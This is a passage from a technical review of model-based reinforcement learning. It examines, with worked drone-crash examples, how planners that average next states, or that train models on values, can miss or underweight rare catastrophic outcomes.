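None of these experiments tested a rare catastrophe, although that is where an averaged state hides the most. A planner that samples from a correct model can also easily miss one. The probability that N independent samples all miss a branch of probability p is (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 0.1 per cent, the 128 samples in Huang's planner would all miss the branch 88 per cent of the time, and the 20 particles in PETS would all miss it 98 per cent of the time.

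Suppose that a drone's route has a 0.1 per cent probability of a crash, and that a crash has a cost of 100,000 because people live below. The expected cost is 100, so a detour with a cost of 15 is worth taking. With 100 samples, the planner computes a crash cost of 0 in about nine decisions out of ten. In the tenth it computes at least 1,000, because one crash in 100 samples gives an estimated risk of 1 per cent. The estimates are correct on average, but the drone still takes the dangerous route about nine times out of ten. A planner with an averaged state would take it every time, so sampling is only a small improvement for a hazard this rare.

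If the drone plans ten times while the hazard is still ahead and draws new samples each time, the probability that the crash never appears in a sample falls to 37 per cent. Replanning helps only if the drone can still turn away when the crash first appears in a sample.

Comparing many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner considers 41 fast routes, each with a 2 per cent risk of a crash, and draws 128 separate samples for each. The probability that a given route's samples include no crash is 7.5 per cent, but the probability that this happens for at least one of the 41 routes is 96 per cent, and the planner will then choose that route over a slower, safe one. Using the same random numbers for all the routes reduces this effect, because a crash then tends to appear on all of them or on none.

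A planner doesn't have to sample if the model lists its branches. Huang describes a method that takes less computation. It computes the cost of each mixture component's central route, multiplies it by the component's probability and adds the results. A crash branch with a probability of 0.1 per cent then adds 0.1 per cent of the crash cost to every estimate. The method ignores the noise within each branch, which mattered near the disc, but a designer could include it by drawing a few samples from every branch and weighting them by the branch's probability.

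The model must first have learned the rare branch. A mixture with too few components can merge a rare outcome with a common one. Huang trains with a penalty that discourages unused components, but notes that it can't guarantee the recovery of rare outcomes. A penalty like this may even make them harder to recover, because it pushes every component to account for a minimum share of the data, which was 10 per cent in the navigation task. A crash that occurs once in a thousand flights has a much smaller share.

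## The view that the average is enough when values are linear

Learning to predict each possible next state separately takes data, and sampling or listing those states takes computation. For some problems this extra work doesn't improve decisions, because a planner that knows only the average next state already picks the best action. Economists proved the first such result in the 1950s, and reinforcement-learning researchers have since found a second condition, a linear value function, which places no limit on the dynamics.

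### Certainty equivalence

Herbert Simon in 1956, and Theil (1957) in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, studied a policy maker who must act over several periods under uncertainty. Theil showed that, under certain conditions, the best first action is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean, a property economists call certainty equivalence. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, state the conditions: the reward is quadratic, the next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and the noise, and the noise is Gaussian with a fixed spread.

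A one-step case shows why this works. A drone at height h receives a command to climb by u metres and should reach height g. Its next height is h + u + w, where the gust w has mean zero and variance v, and the cost is the squared distance from g. Averaging over the gusts gives

E[(h + u + w − g)²] = (h + u − g)² + 2(h + u − g) E[w] + E[w²] = (h + u − g)² + v.

The middle term vanishes because w averages zero. The variance v doesn't depend on u, so the best command is u = g − h, the same as without wind.

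Suppose the drone is at 20 metres and should reach 30, and a gust moves it 5 metres up or down with equal probability. After a climb of 10 metres, the averaged state is 30 metres, but the drone is at either 25 or 35. The expected squared distance from the target is 25, and it is larger for every other command (29 for a climb of 8 metres). Planning with the averaged state therefore gives the best command, even though that state never occurs. The gust is far from Gaussian, but in this one-step case only its mean and fixed variance affect the expected squared distance.

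The planner computes a cost of 0 instead of 25, but the error is the same for every command, so the planner still ranks the commands correctly. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* shows the same result over an unlimited number of steps. In its example, the state shrinks by a tenth at each step, the action and some noise add to it, and the cost is the square of the state plus the square of the action. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the expected total cost from noise rises from 0 to about 250, but the best action is always −0.52 times the state.

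*Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) explains how the result extends from one step to many. If the cost from the next step onwards is quadratic, the noise adds only linear terms, which average to zero, and a squared term that depends on the noise alone. The best action is then a linear function of the state, so the cost one step earlier is also quadratic and the argument repeats. This derivation assumes that the states and actions are unconstrained.

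### Actions that change the spread

Certainty equivalence fails when the action affects the variance. Suppose the wind now multiplies the climb, so that a command of u metres produces either half of u or one and a half times u, with equal probability. The variance is 0.25u², and the expected cost becomes

(h + u − g)² + 0.25u².

The best command is now (g − h)/1.25, or 8 metres, which has an expected cost of 20. A planner using the mean would choose a 10-metre climb, which has an expected cost of 25. The economist William Brainard likewise concluded in 1967 that a policy maker who is unsure of an action's effect should respond less strongly than certainty equivalence implies.

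The choice between a risky route and a detour also changes the variance. For the drone at 30 metres, the variance of the next height is 17.64 square metres on the route with the 2 per cent risk and zero on the detour. The cost also jumps at the boundary where the drone crashes. Simon's and Theil's theorem requires a quadratic cost and a variance that does not depend on the action, so it does not justify using an averaged state to plan around a crash.

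Hansen and Sargent extend the result to a decision maker who distrusts the model and wants a rule that performs acceptably across all the models close to it. The spread of the noise then affects the best action. The decision maker can still plan as if the future were known, as long as the forecast comes from a deliberately pessimistic model, in which the mean of the noise shifts in the harmful direction. A single predicted trajectory can therefore include some allowance for risk, although the proof still needs linear dynamics and a quadratic reward.

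### Value functions that are linear in the features

When the cost is linear, the variance does not affect the expected cost. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (Li and Bertsekas, 2025) begins with an example in which a random matrix multiplies the current state and a function of the action is added to the result, so the spread of the next state depends on the current one. Because the cost is linear in the state, the best achievable future cost is linear as well, and its slope depends only on the average of the random matrix. The planner can replace every random quantity by its mean without changing the best plan. The example is narrow, because the randomness must not depend on the state or the action. The best action at each step is also the same in every state, so a drone with such a problem would gain nothing from replanning.

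Wan and colleagues drop the restrictions on the dynamics. The branches can be anything, and their probabilities can depend on the state and the action. The only requirement is that the value function be linear in the features, the numbers that describe the state. Let x′ be the vector of features of the next state and w a vector of weights, so that V(x′) = w · x′. Then

E[R + γ w · x′] = E[R] + γ w · E[x′].

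The left side is what a planner computes from the full distribution of next states. The right side depends only on the average reward and the average feature vector, which are the two outputs of an expectation model. The weights can be factored out of the average because they are the same for every possible next state.

Suppose the drone's normal flight at 30 metres has a value of −20 and a crash at 0 metres has a value of −1,000. The straight line through these two points is V = −1,000 + 32.67 × height. At the averaged height of 29.4 metres, V is −39.6, which equals the expected value, 0.98 × (−20) + 0.02 × (−1,000). But for a drone flying safely at 15 metres, V is −510, halfway between the values of a normal flight and a crash.

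Adding a crash flag as a state feature solves this. The value can then be −20 − 980 × flag, whatever the height. The averaged flag is 0.02, so the value is again −39.6, and the drone at 15 metres correctly gets −20. The implicit threshold also disappears, because the planner multiplies the flag by a weight instead of comparing it with a boundary.

The converse also holds. If averaging the branches before applying V gives the correct expected value for every pair of branches x and y and every probability p, then V(px + (1 − p)y) = pV(x) + (1 − p)V(y), so V is linear between any two states. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using linear value functions with expectation models. They argue that this is not very restrictive, since the features can be complicated, learned functions of the raw observations.

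The model may need to be nonlinear even when the value function is linear. In an example from Wan and colleagues with two states and a single feature, the agent would learn a weight of 8.89 from real transitions but 0.953 from the best linear model. The best nonlinear model leads to the correct weight because it can return the true average for each feature vector separately.

They then tested such a planning method on two standard problems, a grid of four rooms and a car that must build up momentum to leave a valley. In both, the environment replaced the chosen action with a random one 30 per cent of the time. The learned values converged to the solution that another method computed from two million real steps. The planning method only estimated the value of a fixed way of behaving, so the experiment supports the proof but doesn't show that an agent can choose good actions this way.

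### From two features to the full distribution

Wan and colleagues' two yes-or-no features that never occur together show how much depends on the choice of features. Suppose that they stand for a cable to the left of the drone and a cable to the right, each present half the time, and that the drone can steer around one cable but hits one of them if both are there. The value is then −1,000 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A third feature, "both", makes this value linear:

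| How the cables occur | Average of "left" | Average of "right" | Average of "both" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −250 |
| Always together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −500 |

The first two averages are the same in all three rows, so no weighting of them alone can separate a safe route from a deadly one. With the third feature included, the average is enough for planning.

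Covering every combination becomes harder as features are added. Two yes-or-no features have three combinations in which at least one is present, ten have 1,023, and thirty have more than a billion. A designer rarely needs all of them, but must know which ones affect the value.

In the limit, each possible outcome gets its own indicator feature, which is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. The average of an indicator is the probability of its outcome. For a fair die, the six averages are all 1/6, and together they give the whole distribution. Every function of the outcome is linear in the indicators, because the weight on each indicator can be the function's value for that outcome. An expectation model on these features is therefore a distribution model, so the cases for separate branches and for averages differ only in how many features the model should predict.

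With indicators, a planner can handle penalties that change after training. For example, a drone's state could include an indicator for each of 100,000 cells, made by dividing a suburb of one square kilometre into squares 10 metres wide and ten bands of height. When the city declares a no-fly zone, the operator only has to add a penalty to the weights of the cells inside it, because the averaged state already contains the probability that the drone enters each of them.

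Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to expectation models of whole behaviours, such as walking to a doorway and stopping there. Such a model averages over both when and where the behaviour ends. In a grid of two rooms, they trained the model on random wandering, and planning came close to the best possible result after about 20,000 steps of data. Each of the 72 cells had its own indicator, so the average was already a distribution over cells, discounted for the time taken. The experiment therefore can't show whether a smaller set of features would be enough. For larger problems, they argue more generally that the world is far bigger than the agent, so no model can be complete and accurate, and predicting averages is a reasonable way to deal with this limitation.

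### One next action for every branch

Wan and colleagues estimated the value of a fixed behaviour, but choosing better actions requires taking a maximum, which isn't linear. Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, showed that an expectation model still works if the planner updates state values, but not if it updates action values.

An action value is the total future reward expected after taking a particular action in a particular state. A common learning method, Q-learning, updates it from real transitions, using the reward plus the highest action value in the state that follows. To do the same in simulation, a planner needs the average of those maxima. Suppose that each action a′ has its own weights, so that its value in the next state s′ is w(a′) · s′. With an averaged state the planner can compute only the right-hand side of

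E[ max w(a′) · s′ ] ≥ max w(a′) · E[s′].

On the left, the agent sees which branch occurred before choosing the best action for it, while on the right it chooses one action for all branches. The left side is never smaller, so an averaged state makes the planner undervalue situations in which it could react to the branch that occurred.

Kudashkina and colleagues give a counterexample with three states. In state 1, action A leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In state 2, action A earns 0 and action B earns −5. In state 3, the rewards are reversed. An agent that observes its state can always earn 0, so action A in state 1 is worth 0. The averaged state is half state 2 and half state 3, and both actions appear to earn −2.5 there. A planner that uses the averaged state therefore values action A in state 1 at −2.5.

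In their test, Q-learning reached an average reward close to −0.25, but planning with a learned expectation model and action values did not. An agent that takes a random action a tenth of the time would be expected to fall about 0.25 short of 0, since half of those actions would be wrong and each would reduce the reward by 5. Each state had its own indicator feature, so the expected feature vector gave the complete distribution over next states. The error still occurred because the update took the maximum after averaging.

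The same error can make a drone too cautious. Suppose that a route weakens a motor 2 per cent of the time, and the drone's sensors detect this at the next step. Flying on has a penalty of 0 with a sound motor and 1,000 with a weak one, and landing at once has a penalty of 50. A drone that lands only when its sensors detect a weak motor has an expected penalty of 0.02 × 50 = 1. A planner that has to pick one response for both cases computes an expected penalty of 20 for flying on and 50 for landing. It therefore assigns the route a penalty of 20 and takes a detour with a penalty of 5.

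To avoid this, Kudashkina and colleagues update the value of the current state:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ w · s̄(s, a) ],

where s̄(s, a) is the averaged next state. The maximum is now over the current action, which the agent has to choose before it knows the outcome. The best reaction in each branch is already part of that branch's own value. In the drone example, the sound motor has a value of 0 and the weak one −50, and their average is −1, as it should be. To act, the agent computes the bracket for every available action and takes the highest. This means more computation at the moment of decision than looking up a stored action value.

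Kudashkina and colleagues compared the methods in a corridor of nine cells where moves sometimes went the wrong way and the goal switched ends every 500 episodes. After the first switch, the average reward of Q-learning fell to about −7. Planning with action values recovered faster but did worse overall. Planning with state values performed well and recovered fastest at every switch. The corridor is an easy test for linear values, though, because each cell had a random vector of 14 features, which is usually enough for a linear function to give each cell any value.

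*A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the restriction as settled, stating that in a stochastic environment an expectation model can produce invalid states and harmful updates unless the agent learns only state values. Its method avoids the problem by planning between a small number of subgoals instead of modeling next states.

### Outcomes that end the episode

Many rare failures end the task, and Kudashkina and colleagues treat such endings separately. Their general model returns three things for each state and action: the expected reward, the probability β that the episode ends at this step, and the average next state if it doesn't end, ŝ. The planner computes

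r(s, a) + γ (1 − β(s, a)) V(ŝ(s, a)).

For the drone at 30 metres, β is 0.02 and ŝ is a normal flight at 30 metres, since the average no longer includes the crashed drone. If a crash has a reward of −1,000, it contributes −20 to the expected reward. The flights that continue contribute 0.98 × (−20) = −19.6, so the total is again −39.6, ignoring the discount and the reward for the step itself. This is correct even for a nonlinear value function, because only one surviving outcome is possible. If the surviving drones were equally likely to be at 10 or 50 metres, ŝ would be 30 metres, and a nonlinear value function could again give the wrong expected value.

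With a linear value function, the model can combine β and ŝ into one vector by treating the end of the episode as a state whose features are all zero. Suppose the features are a constant 1 and the height. A flight that continues is (1, 30), a crash is (0, 0), and their average with a 2% chance of a crash is (0.98, 29.4). A drone that always flies at 29.4 metres is (1, 29.4). The heights are the same, but the first feature differs because its average is the probability that the flight continues. This feature helps only with failures that end the episode, so a drone that loses its parcel and flies on needs another feature to record the loss.

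### Hazards that the features leave out

Wan and colleagues' proof compares two models that use the same value function, but it doesn't show that the value function is accurate. Suppose the only features are a constant and the height. In the data, 49 per cent of drones fly at 15 metres, 49 per cent fly at 30 metres, and 2 per cent have crashed and lie on the ground. Flying has a value of −20 and a crash has a value of −1,000. The least-squares line fitted to these values gives about 13 at 30 metres and −186 on the ground.

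With this line, a 2 per cent risk of falling from 30 metres lowers the value by 0.6 × 6.64, or about 4, but the correct figure is 0.02 × 980 = 19.6. The planner would therefore reject a detour that lowers the value by 5. It would also reject the detour if it used the full distribution, because weighting the two fitted values by 0.98 and 0.02 gives the same number as the fitted value at the average height. The error comes from the fitted line, which understates the harm of the fall, and not from averaging.

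If the features record only position and speed, a wrecked drone in a garden has the same features as one that has landed there to make a delivery. A linear value function must give both the same value, whatever its weights, and neither a better model nor more samples would help. A separate prediction of the expected reward can still include the immediate penalty for a crash, but not the crash's effect on later rewards.

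The model also has to average the features themselves. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) tests a case where it doesn't. An agent walks ten steps along a hallway, and each step to the right gives a reward of −1. If it reaches the end when a status light is at full brightness, it wins a prize, and two prize lights come on. From then on, each move to the right gives a reward of 3. The status light follows a fixed pattern that depends on its last two values, but the model uses only the current one, so the outcome is uncertain to the model.

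Talvitie and colleagues gave the agent the exact least-squares model. It predicted a brightness of 1/3 for each prize light on the step into the prize location, a value the lights never take. The agent's value table counted anything below 0.5 as off, so the model in effect never predicted a prize. Agents that planned five steps ahead with it never learned to walk to the right. Agents that used only one simulated step did slightly better but still failed, while Q-learning found a good policy without a model.

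A value table is linear in indicator features, one for each entry. If the model had predicted the average of each indicator instead of the brightness of the lights, the table would have weighted the winning entry by its probability. Even then, because the agent used action values, the update could have been too low wherever the best action differs between branches.

Agents using the sample model also failed to learn good policies. The model drew the two lights independently, so it gave the prize a probability of 1/9. In a version with ten prize lights, that probability fell to 1 in 59,049, although the task was the same. As in the two-cable problem, separate predictions for each light don't show how often the lights come on together. To address this, Talvitie and colleagues compute the lowest and highest outcomes the model allows and rely less on simulated experience when the two are far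 apart.

### Value functions in deep agents

Deep-learning agents rarely meet the linearity condition. MuZero, for example, computes the value by passing its predicted state through a neural network, which is nonlinear in its input. The proof can't extend to these agents in general, because the result holds only for value functions that are linear between all possible states. Kudashkina and colleagues left nonlinear value functions to future work. Since then, Sutton and colleagues have kept their values linear, and Talvitie and colleagues have limited when the agent relies on its model.

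A designer could still meet the linearity condition inside a deep network. The last layer usually computes the value as a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, so the average is enough for the last layer if the model predicts those numbers. Suppose one of them is 1 when the drone is on the ground and 0 when it is above 1 metre. A model that predicts the height returns 29.4 metres, from which the network computes 0. A model trained by squared error to predict this number directly returns 0.02, because it averages after the nonlinear step instead of before.

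This arrangement has drawbacks that a hand-made crash flag doesn't. The numbers in the last hidden layer change while the value network trains, so the model has to keep relearning its targets. They also contain only what the current value function needs, much like the idea behind models trained to match values. If the city adds a no-fly zone, the layer may not distinguish the cells inside it from those outside, and the operator would have to retrain the network and then the model.

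## The view that a predicted state need not resemble a real one

An averaged state may be one that cannot occur. Some researchers argue that a predicted state need not be a possible one, because a planner uses it only to choose the best action. Some of them train the model so that the predicted state has the right value, even if it is wrong in other ways. Others train the model to predict a learned vector, from which the encoder can omit unpredictable details.

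### Training the model on values

MuZero learns its model from values, and so does TD-MPC, a planning method for simulated robots. Let z be the current latent state, f(z, a) the latent state that the model predicts after action a, and z′ the one that the encoder computes from the next observation. The simplest loss of this kind is

(V(f(z, a)) − V(z′))².

MuZero uses a closely related loss, which replaces V(z′) with the reward that followed z′ plus the discounted value of the state after that. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) treats both as part of one family of losses, which differ in how many steps the model runs and how many real rewards enter the target.

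Each loss is a squared error on a single number and doesn't compare f(z, a) with z′ directly. The best prediction of that number is its conditional mean. For the drone with a 2 per cent risk of a fall, the value of the predicted state should be −39.6, the expected value calculated earlier. A model trained on heights predicts 29.4 metres, and a value function that drops only near the ground gives that height a value of about −20. If a safe detour has a value of −25, the planner takes it with the value-trained model but not with the height-trained one.

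Training on values can also save model capacity. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, give the example of clouds in a vehicle's video feed, which a model need not represent if they don't affect the reward.

### One state that has the average value

A drone with 20 seconds of safe flight left has a value of −20, so one with 39.6 seconds left has a value of −39.6. A deterministic model could therefore predict a drone flying safely at 30 metres, 39.6 seconds from its destination. This state is neither a possible result of the risky step nor the average of the two real outcomes, but it has exactly the value the planner needs.

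Voelcker and colleagues first proved in 2023 that such a state exists under fairly general conditions, and the 2025 paper repeats the proof. The conditions are:

- The state space is compact, connected and metrizable. For states made of ordinary numbers, this means that the set of possible states is bounded, includes its own edges and forms a single piece.
- The probabilities of the next states change continuously with the current state.
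- The encoder is continuous and never gives two different states the same latent state, and the latent space is metrizable too.
- The value function is continuous on the latent space.

There is then a function f* such that, for every state x with encoding φ(x),

V(f*(φ(x))) = E[ V(φ(x′)) | x ].

The proof first shows that at least one latent state has exactly the average value. Because V is continuous and the set of encoded states is compact and connected, V takes every value between its minimum and maximum on that set, and any average of its values lies in that range. A theorem by Bertsekas and Shreve then guarantees that a single measurable function maps every state to such a point. This function also minimises the simple value loss above.

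The result shows only that such a function exists, and Voelcker and colleagues note that learning it may be very hard. A measurable function can be discontinuous, so two nearly identical states may need predictions that are far apart, which is difficult for a neural network. The result also covers only one step, so it doesn't establish what happens when the model continues from a state such as that of the drone 39.6 seconds from its destination.

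The requirement that the state space form one piece matters for crashes. Suppose a drone either works or is wrecked, with nothing in between, and no flight lasts longer than 100 seconds. Working drones then have values between 0 and −100, and wrecks have a value of −1,000. At a 2 per cent risk of a crash, some real state still has the expected value, but at a 50 per cent risk the expected value is −510, which no real state has. A trained network might still output a vector with that value, because it can output vectors that encode no real state and the value network assigns a number to those too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

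Many latent states can share the value −39.6, and the loss is the same for all of them. The predicted drone could be north or south of its destination, so the operator can't use its position to apply a new penalty, such as one for a no-fly zone. The planner also can't distinguish a −39.6 caused by a possible crash from one caused by a long flight, so it can't prepare for the crash.

### A random model trained on values can lose the rare branch

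The value loss works less well for models that draw their predictions at random. If the model draws a next state x̂ and the records contain x′, Voelcker and colleagues show that the expected loss is the squared difference between the averages of V(x̂) and V(x′), plus the variance of V(x̂), plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. The variance term penalises the model for any spread in the values of its predictions, even when the spread is correct.

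The drone shows how badly this can turn out. Let the model choose only between a normal flight and a crash, and let q be the probability that it gives to the crash. Leaving out the constant term, the expected loss is

980² × [ (q − 0.02)² + q(1 − q) ] = 980² × (0.0004 + 0.96q).

The loss rises with q, the probability the model gives the crash, so it is lowest when q is zero. The loss is then about 384, compared with about 18,800 for a model with the correct probability of 2 per cent. But the average value of the first model's predictions is −20 instead of the correct −39.6. A loss meant to make the value accurate would therefore train a stochastic model to ignore the crash.

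Averaging the values of k draws before comparing them with the record divides the variance term by k. In this example, though, the best q stays at zero until k exceeds 25, and is still only about 1.5 per cent with 100 draws. Rarer crashes require more draws before the best q rises above zero.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the variance of V(x̂) from at least two draws and subtracting it. In the drone example this leaves 980² × (q − 0.02)², which is smallest when q is the correct probability, 0.02. They tested the correction on 1,000 random problems, each with 50 states and 10 possible successors per state. The corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values except when transitions were nearly deterministic.

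A deterministic model has no variance to penalise, so the uncorrected loss suits it. This partly explains why deterministic models are common in this line of work.

### Values learned from the wrong branch

MuZero uses its loss to train the value function as well as the model. Voelcker and colleagues (2023) proved that this gives wrong values in a random environment, even if the model has exactly the right probabilities. The proof assumes a fixed policy, a value function that isn't constant, and a family of functions that contains the right answer.

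The error arises because the model's draw and the recorded outcome are independent. The model may draw a normal flight when the record contains a crash, and training then pushes the value of a normal flight towards the return after a crash. If both outcomes can follow only from the risky step, this loss is lowest when both have the average value, −39.6. A normal flight would then appear about twice as bad as it is, and a wreck only 1/25 as bad. Here the averaging affects the value function instead of the predicted state.

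Voelcker and colleagues measured the error on 16 random problems with 50 states. In the problems summarised below, each state led to one main successor with probability 0.75 and to other states otherwise. They restricted the rank of the transition matrix in some models, which caps how many independent patterns those models can represent. The table gives the average error of the learned values for three training methods.

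| Rank of the model | Value loss, for the model only | MuZero loss, for model and values | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no limit) | 0.003 | 2.51 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.26 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 4.32 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 5.14 | 2.63 |

When the model's rank was not limited, training it on values worked no better than training it to predict the states themselves. Training on values did better at ranks 5 and 10, where the model couldn't represent everything. The MuZero loss did badly even without a rank limit, but when Voelcker and colleagues used it to train only the model and learned the values separately, it did about as well as the value loss.

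Another test of the effect used a simulated humanoid that had to run, with random noise added to its actions. Small amounts of noise made little difference. With large noise, the agent that used the MuZero loss performed no better than a baseline with no value loss, while the performance of the agent that trained only its model on values dropped less.

This test is weaker evidence than the proof. The proof replaces the model with the true random transitions, but the humanoid agents used deterministic models, for which the 2025 paper lists the MuZero loss as sound. Something else may therefore have contributed to the drop. The noise also didn't create separate branches. One version drew it from two bell curves, but their centres were only two standard deviations apart, so the curves merged into a single peak.

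### Random and deterministic models on simulated bodies

In 2025, Voelcker and colleagues compared deterministic latent models with models that output a Gaussian, keeping the rest of the training the same. They used seven tasks in which a simulated humanoid or dog learns to move. The Gaussian models did better on the dog tasks. On the humanoid tasks the gap was smaller, and a deterministic model trained with the simple value loss did best overall.

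The simulator is deterministic, so the Gaussian models can't have gained from representing several real outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors. If a model wrongly predicts that one exact movement earns a high reward, a random model also produces neighbouring movements with lower predicted rewards. The result supports using random models, but it is little evidence about rare crashes, which a single Gaussian represents poorly.

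### Adding squared error back

A value loss alone often doesn't train a latent model reliably, especially early on, when the value function is still poor. The original MuZero used no other loss for its latent states, but several later agents add a second one that penalises the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next observation. The best prediction under this added loss is the average latent state. Voelcker and colleagues point out that the two losses agree only if

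E[V(z′)] = V(E[z′]),

which in general requires the linear value function of Wan and colleagues' proof.

The two losses can conflict. In an invented example, the latent state is one number z, which is 0 for a normal flight and 1 for a crash, and the value is −20 − 980z³. The value loss is smallest at z = 0.27, where the value is −39.6, but the added loss is smallest at the average z, 0.02. If the designer rescales the values to span a range of 1 and weights both losses equally, their sum is smallest at almost exactly 0.02. The value there is −20.01, which barely reflects the risk of a crash.

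The added loss outweighs the value loss because the crash is rare. Ignoring a 2 per cent risk produces a squared value error of only 0.02² = 0.0004, while moving z from 0.02 to 0.27 increases the added loss by 0.06. A larger weight on the value loss could reverse this, but the weight would have to grow as the crash became rarer.

The proof that a deterministic model can match the expected value therefore doesn't apply to an agent trained with both losses. Voelcker and colleagues still found the added loss necessary for good results on the humanoid tasks. In 2023 they left the problem of stabilising training without this bias to future work.

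### Leaving out what can't be predicted

JEPAs are joint-embedding models that predict learned vectors. Yann LeCun introduced them in 2022 as a way to learn world models, and he co-authored a recent example, *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). According to that paper, a JEPA concentrates on "capturing the most relevant features needed to predict future states" rather than trying to model every aspect of the environment. JEPAs are trained without rewards, so a planner can use the same model for many tasks.

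The model has an encoder, which turns a camera image into a vector of 192 numbers, and a predictor, which estimates the next vector from the current one and the action. Both learn together, from the loss

‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ R(Z),

where ẑ′ is the predicted vector, z′ is the encoding of the next image and R(Z) is a penalty on the whole set of vectors. The encoder can lower the first term by leaving out whatever changes unpredictably, such as leaves moving in the wind. In the words of Maes and colleagues, the encoder "is incentivized to learn a predictable representation".

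In the extreme case, the encoder would give every image the same vector, a collapse like the one in Dinh and Vo's text model. The penalty R prevents this by projecting the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and comparing their distribution in each direction with a bell curve of fixed width. The vectors therefore have to vary in every direction, and the first term is smallest when they vary in ways that the predictor can predict.

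Huang also favours predicting learned vectors, and supports this with an argument from information theory that divides each image into signal and noise. A model that predicts pixels scores better if it stores information about both, so it uses part of its capacity on the noise, while a model that predicts vectors can ignore the noise. The argument works best for irrelevant detail that is partly predictable, such as drifting clouds, or for models that have to reconstruct the current image. If the noise is new at every step, no state can contain information about it in advance, so a pixel model trained by squared error would predict the average.

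Maes and colleagues tested their model on four simulated tasks. It reached the goal more often than two earlier JEPA models at pushing a block into position and moving a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse than one of them at moving a cube with a robot arm, and worse than both at walking between two rooms. Planning was up to 48 times faster than with a model built on a large pretrained encoder. None of the tasks was designed to have several possible outcomes, so the results don't show how the model performs in that case.

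In the block task, a linear readout recovered the positions of the agent and the block from the vector with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. When Maes and colleagues moved an object to a random place partway through a recording, the prediction error rose sharply. Changing an object's colour had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. This supports the claim that the vectors represent physical facts more strongly than appearance. However, images decoded from the predicted vectors in the cube task lost some fine details, including the angle of the robot's gripper, which can matter for grasping.

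A crash is also hard to predict, so the loss could lead the encoder to omit it along with the leaves. Whether it does depends on what the records contain after a crash. Suppose that each recorded flight has ten steps and that 2 per cent of the drones crash at the fourth step. If the recording continues after the crash, the drone stays on the ground, and about 86 per cent of the variance of a crash flag is predictable from the step before. Keeping the flag can then reduce the loss. If the recording stops at the crash, only about 2 per cent of the variance is predictable, and the flag looks much like noise. In that case, it might help to keep recording crashed drones for a while.

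### The average of what the encoder keeps

Even if an encoder leaves out unpredictable detail, a predictor trained by squared error still averages the branches that remain. Huang lists futures with several branches as "Not supported" by a deterministic JEPA. If the encoder keeps the difference between a flying drone and a wreck, the predictor returns the average of the two vectors. If the encoder drops the difference, the two vectors are the same and the planner can't detect the crash.

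The average does the least harm if one direction of the vector happens to indicate whether there is a crash, but the loss does not require this.

The planner of Maes and colleagues uses a different cost, the squared distance between the last predicted vector and the vector of a goal image. If a normal flight ends exactly at the goal vector, a wreck lies at a distance of 10 from it, and the risk of a crash is 2 per cent, the expected cost is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The averaged vector lies 0.2 from the goal, so the planner computes a cost of 0.2² = 0.04, which is 50 times too low. In general, the computed cost is the true cost multiplied by the crash probability, so it is too low by a larger factor when crashes are rarer. This can lead the planner to choose a risky route over a safe detour, whose cost it does not underestimate in this way.

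Huang's alternative, VJEPA, keeps the learned vectors but predicts a probability distribution over them, from which the planner can draw samples. Since a single Gaussian has only one peak, Huang also allows mixtures, like the one *MDN-VJEPA* uses in its navigation task.

### Classification instead of regression

A model can also predict probabilities for a fixed set of codes and learn by classification. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) compares this with squared error. Its latent state has 512 components, and each component is one of 15 codes. A code is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, where the first takes one of five evenly spaced values and the second one of three. Cross-entropy trains the predicted probabilities against the code that occurred. During training, the model draws codes at random according to these probabilities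 and predicts the next step from them.

Scannell and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time on 20 simulated control tasks:

| Latent state | Loss | Next state in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Squared error | Deterministic | Learned more slowly than the models with codes |
| Codes | Squared error | Deterministic | Better than continuous |
| Codes | Cross-entropy | Deterministic | Worse than with random draws |
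| Codes | Cross-entropy | Random draws | Best |

The last two rows use the same codes and the same loss, so the gain between them comes from the random draws, as Scannell and colleagues also conclude. But randomness didn't help every kind of latent state. When they kept the latent states continuous and trained the model to return a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, learning sometimes sped up on one set of ten tasks but got much worse on the other. If representing several branches were the main reason for the gain, the mixture should have helped too.

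Scannell and colleagues remark that random dynamics helped even though the environments were deterministic, so branches are an unlikely explanation for the improvement. As with the simulated dog, the random draws may have helped by exposing the rest of the agent to a wider range of predicted states during training.

When the planner scores a sequence of actions, it uses the probability-weighted average of the codes instead of sampling one, because sampling would add unwanted randomness. Scannell and colleagues acknowledge that this average may not be a valid code, but they think it works because the codes are ordered, so an average falls between neighbouring codes.

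That explanation fits tasks in which the likely codes are close together. Suppose the first number of a code is −1 for a normal flight and 1 for a crash. With a 2 per cent risk of a crash, the average is −0.96, which is close to a normal flight. With equal probabilities it is 0, a valid value that stands for something else. In both cases the classifier gave the correct probability of a crash, and the planner discarded it by averaging the codes.

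Drawing codes while planning would avoid the average but could produce a different error. The model can't list all combinations of 512 components with 15 codes each, so it has to give each component its own probabilities. The codes would then be drawn separately, much like the prize lights in Talvitie and colleagues' sample model, and could combine the height of a flying drone with the speed of a falling one.

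## The view that deterministic models plan as well in practice

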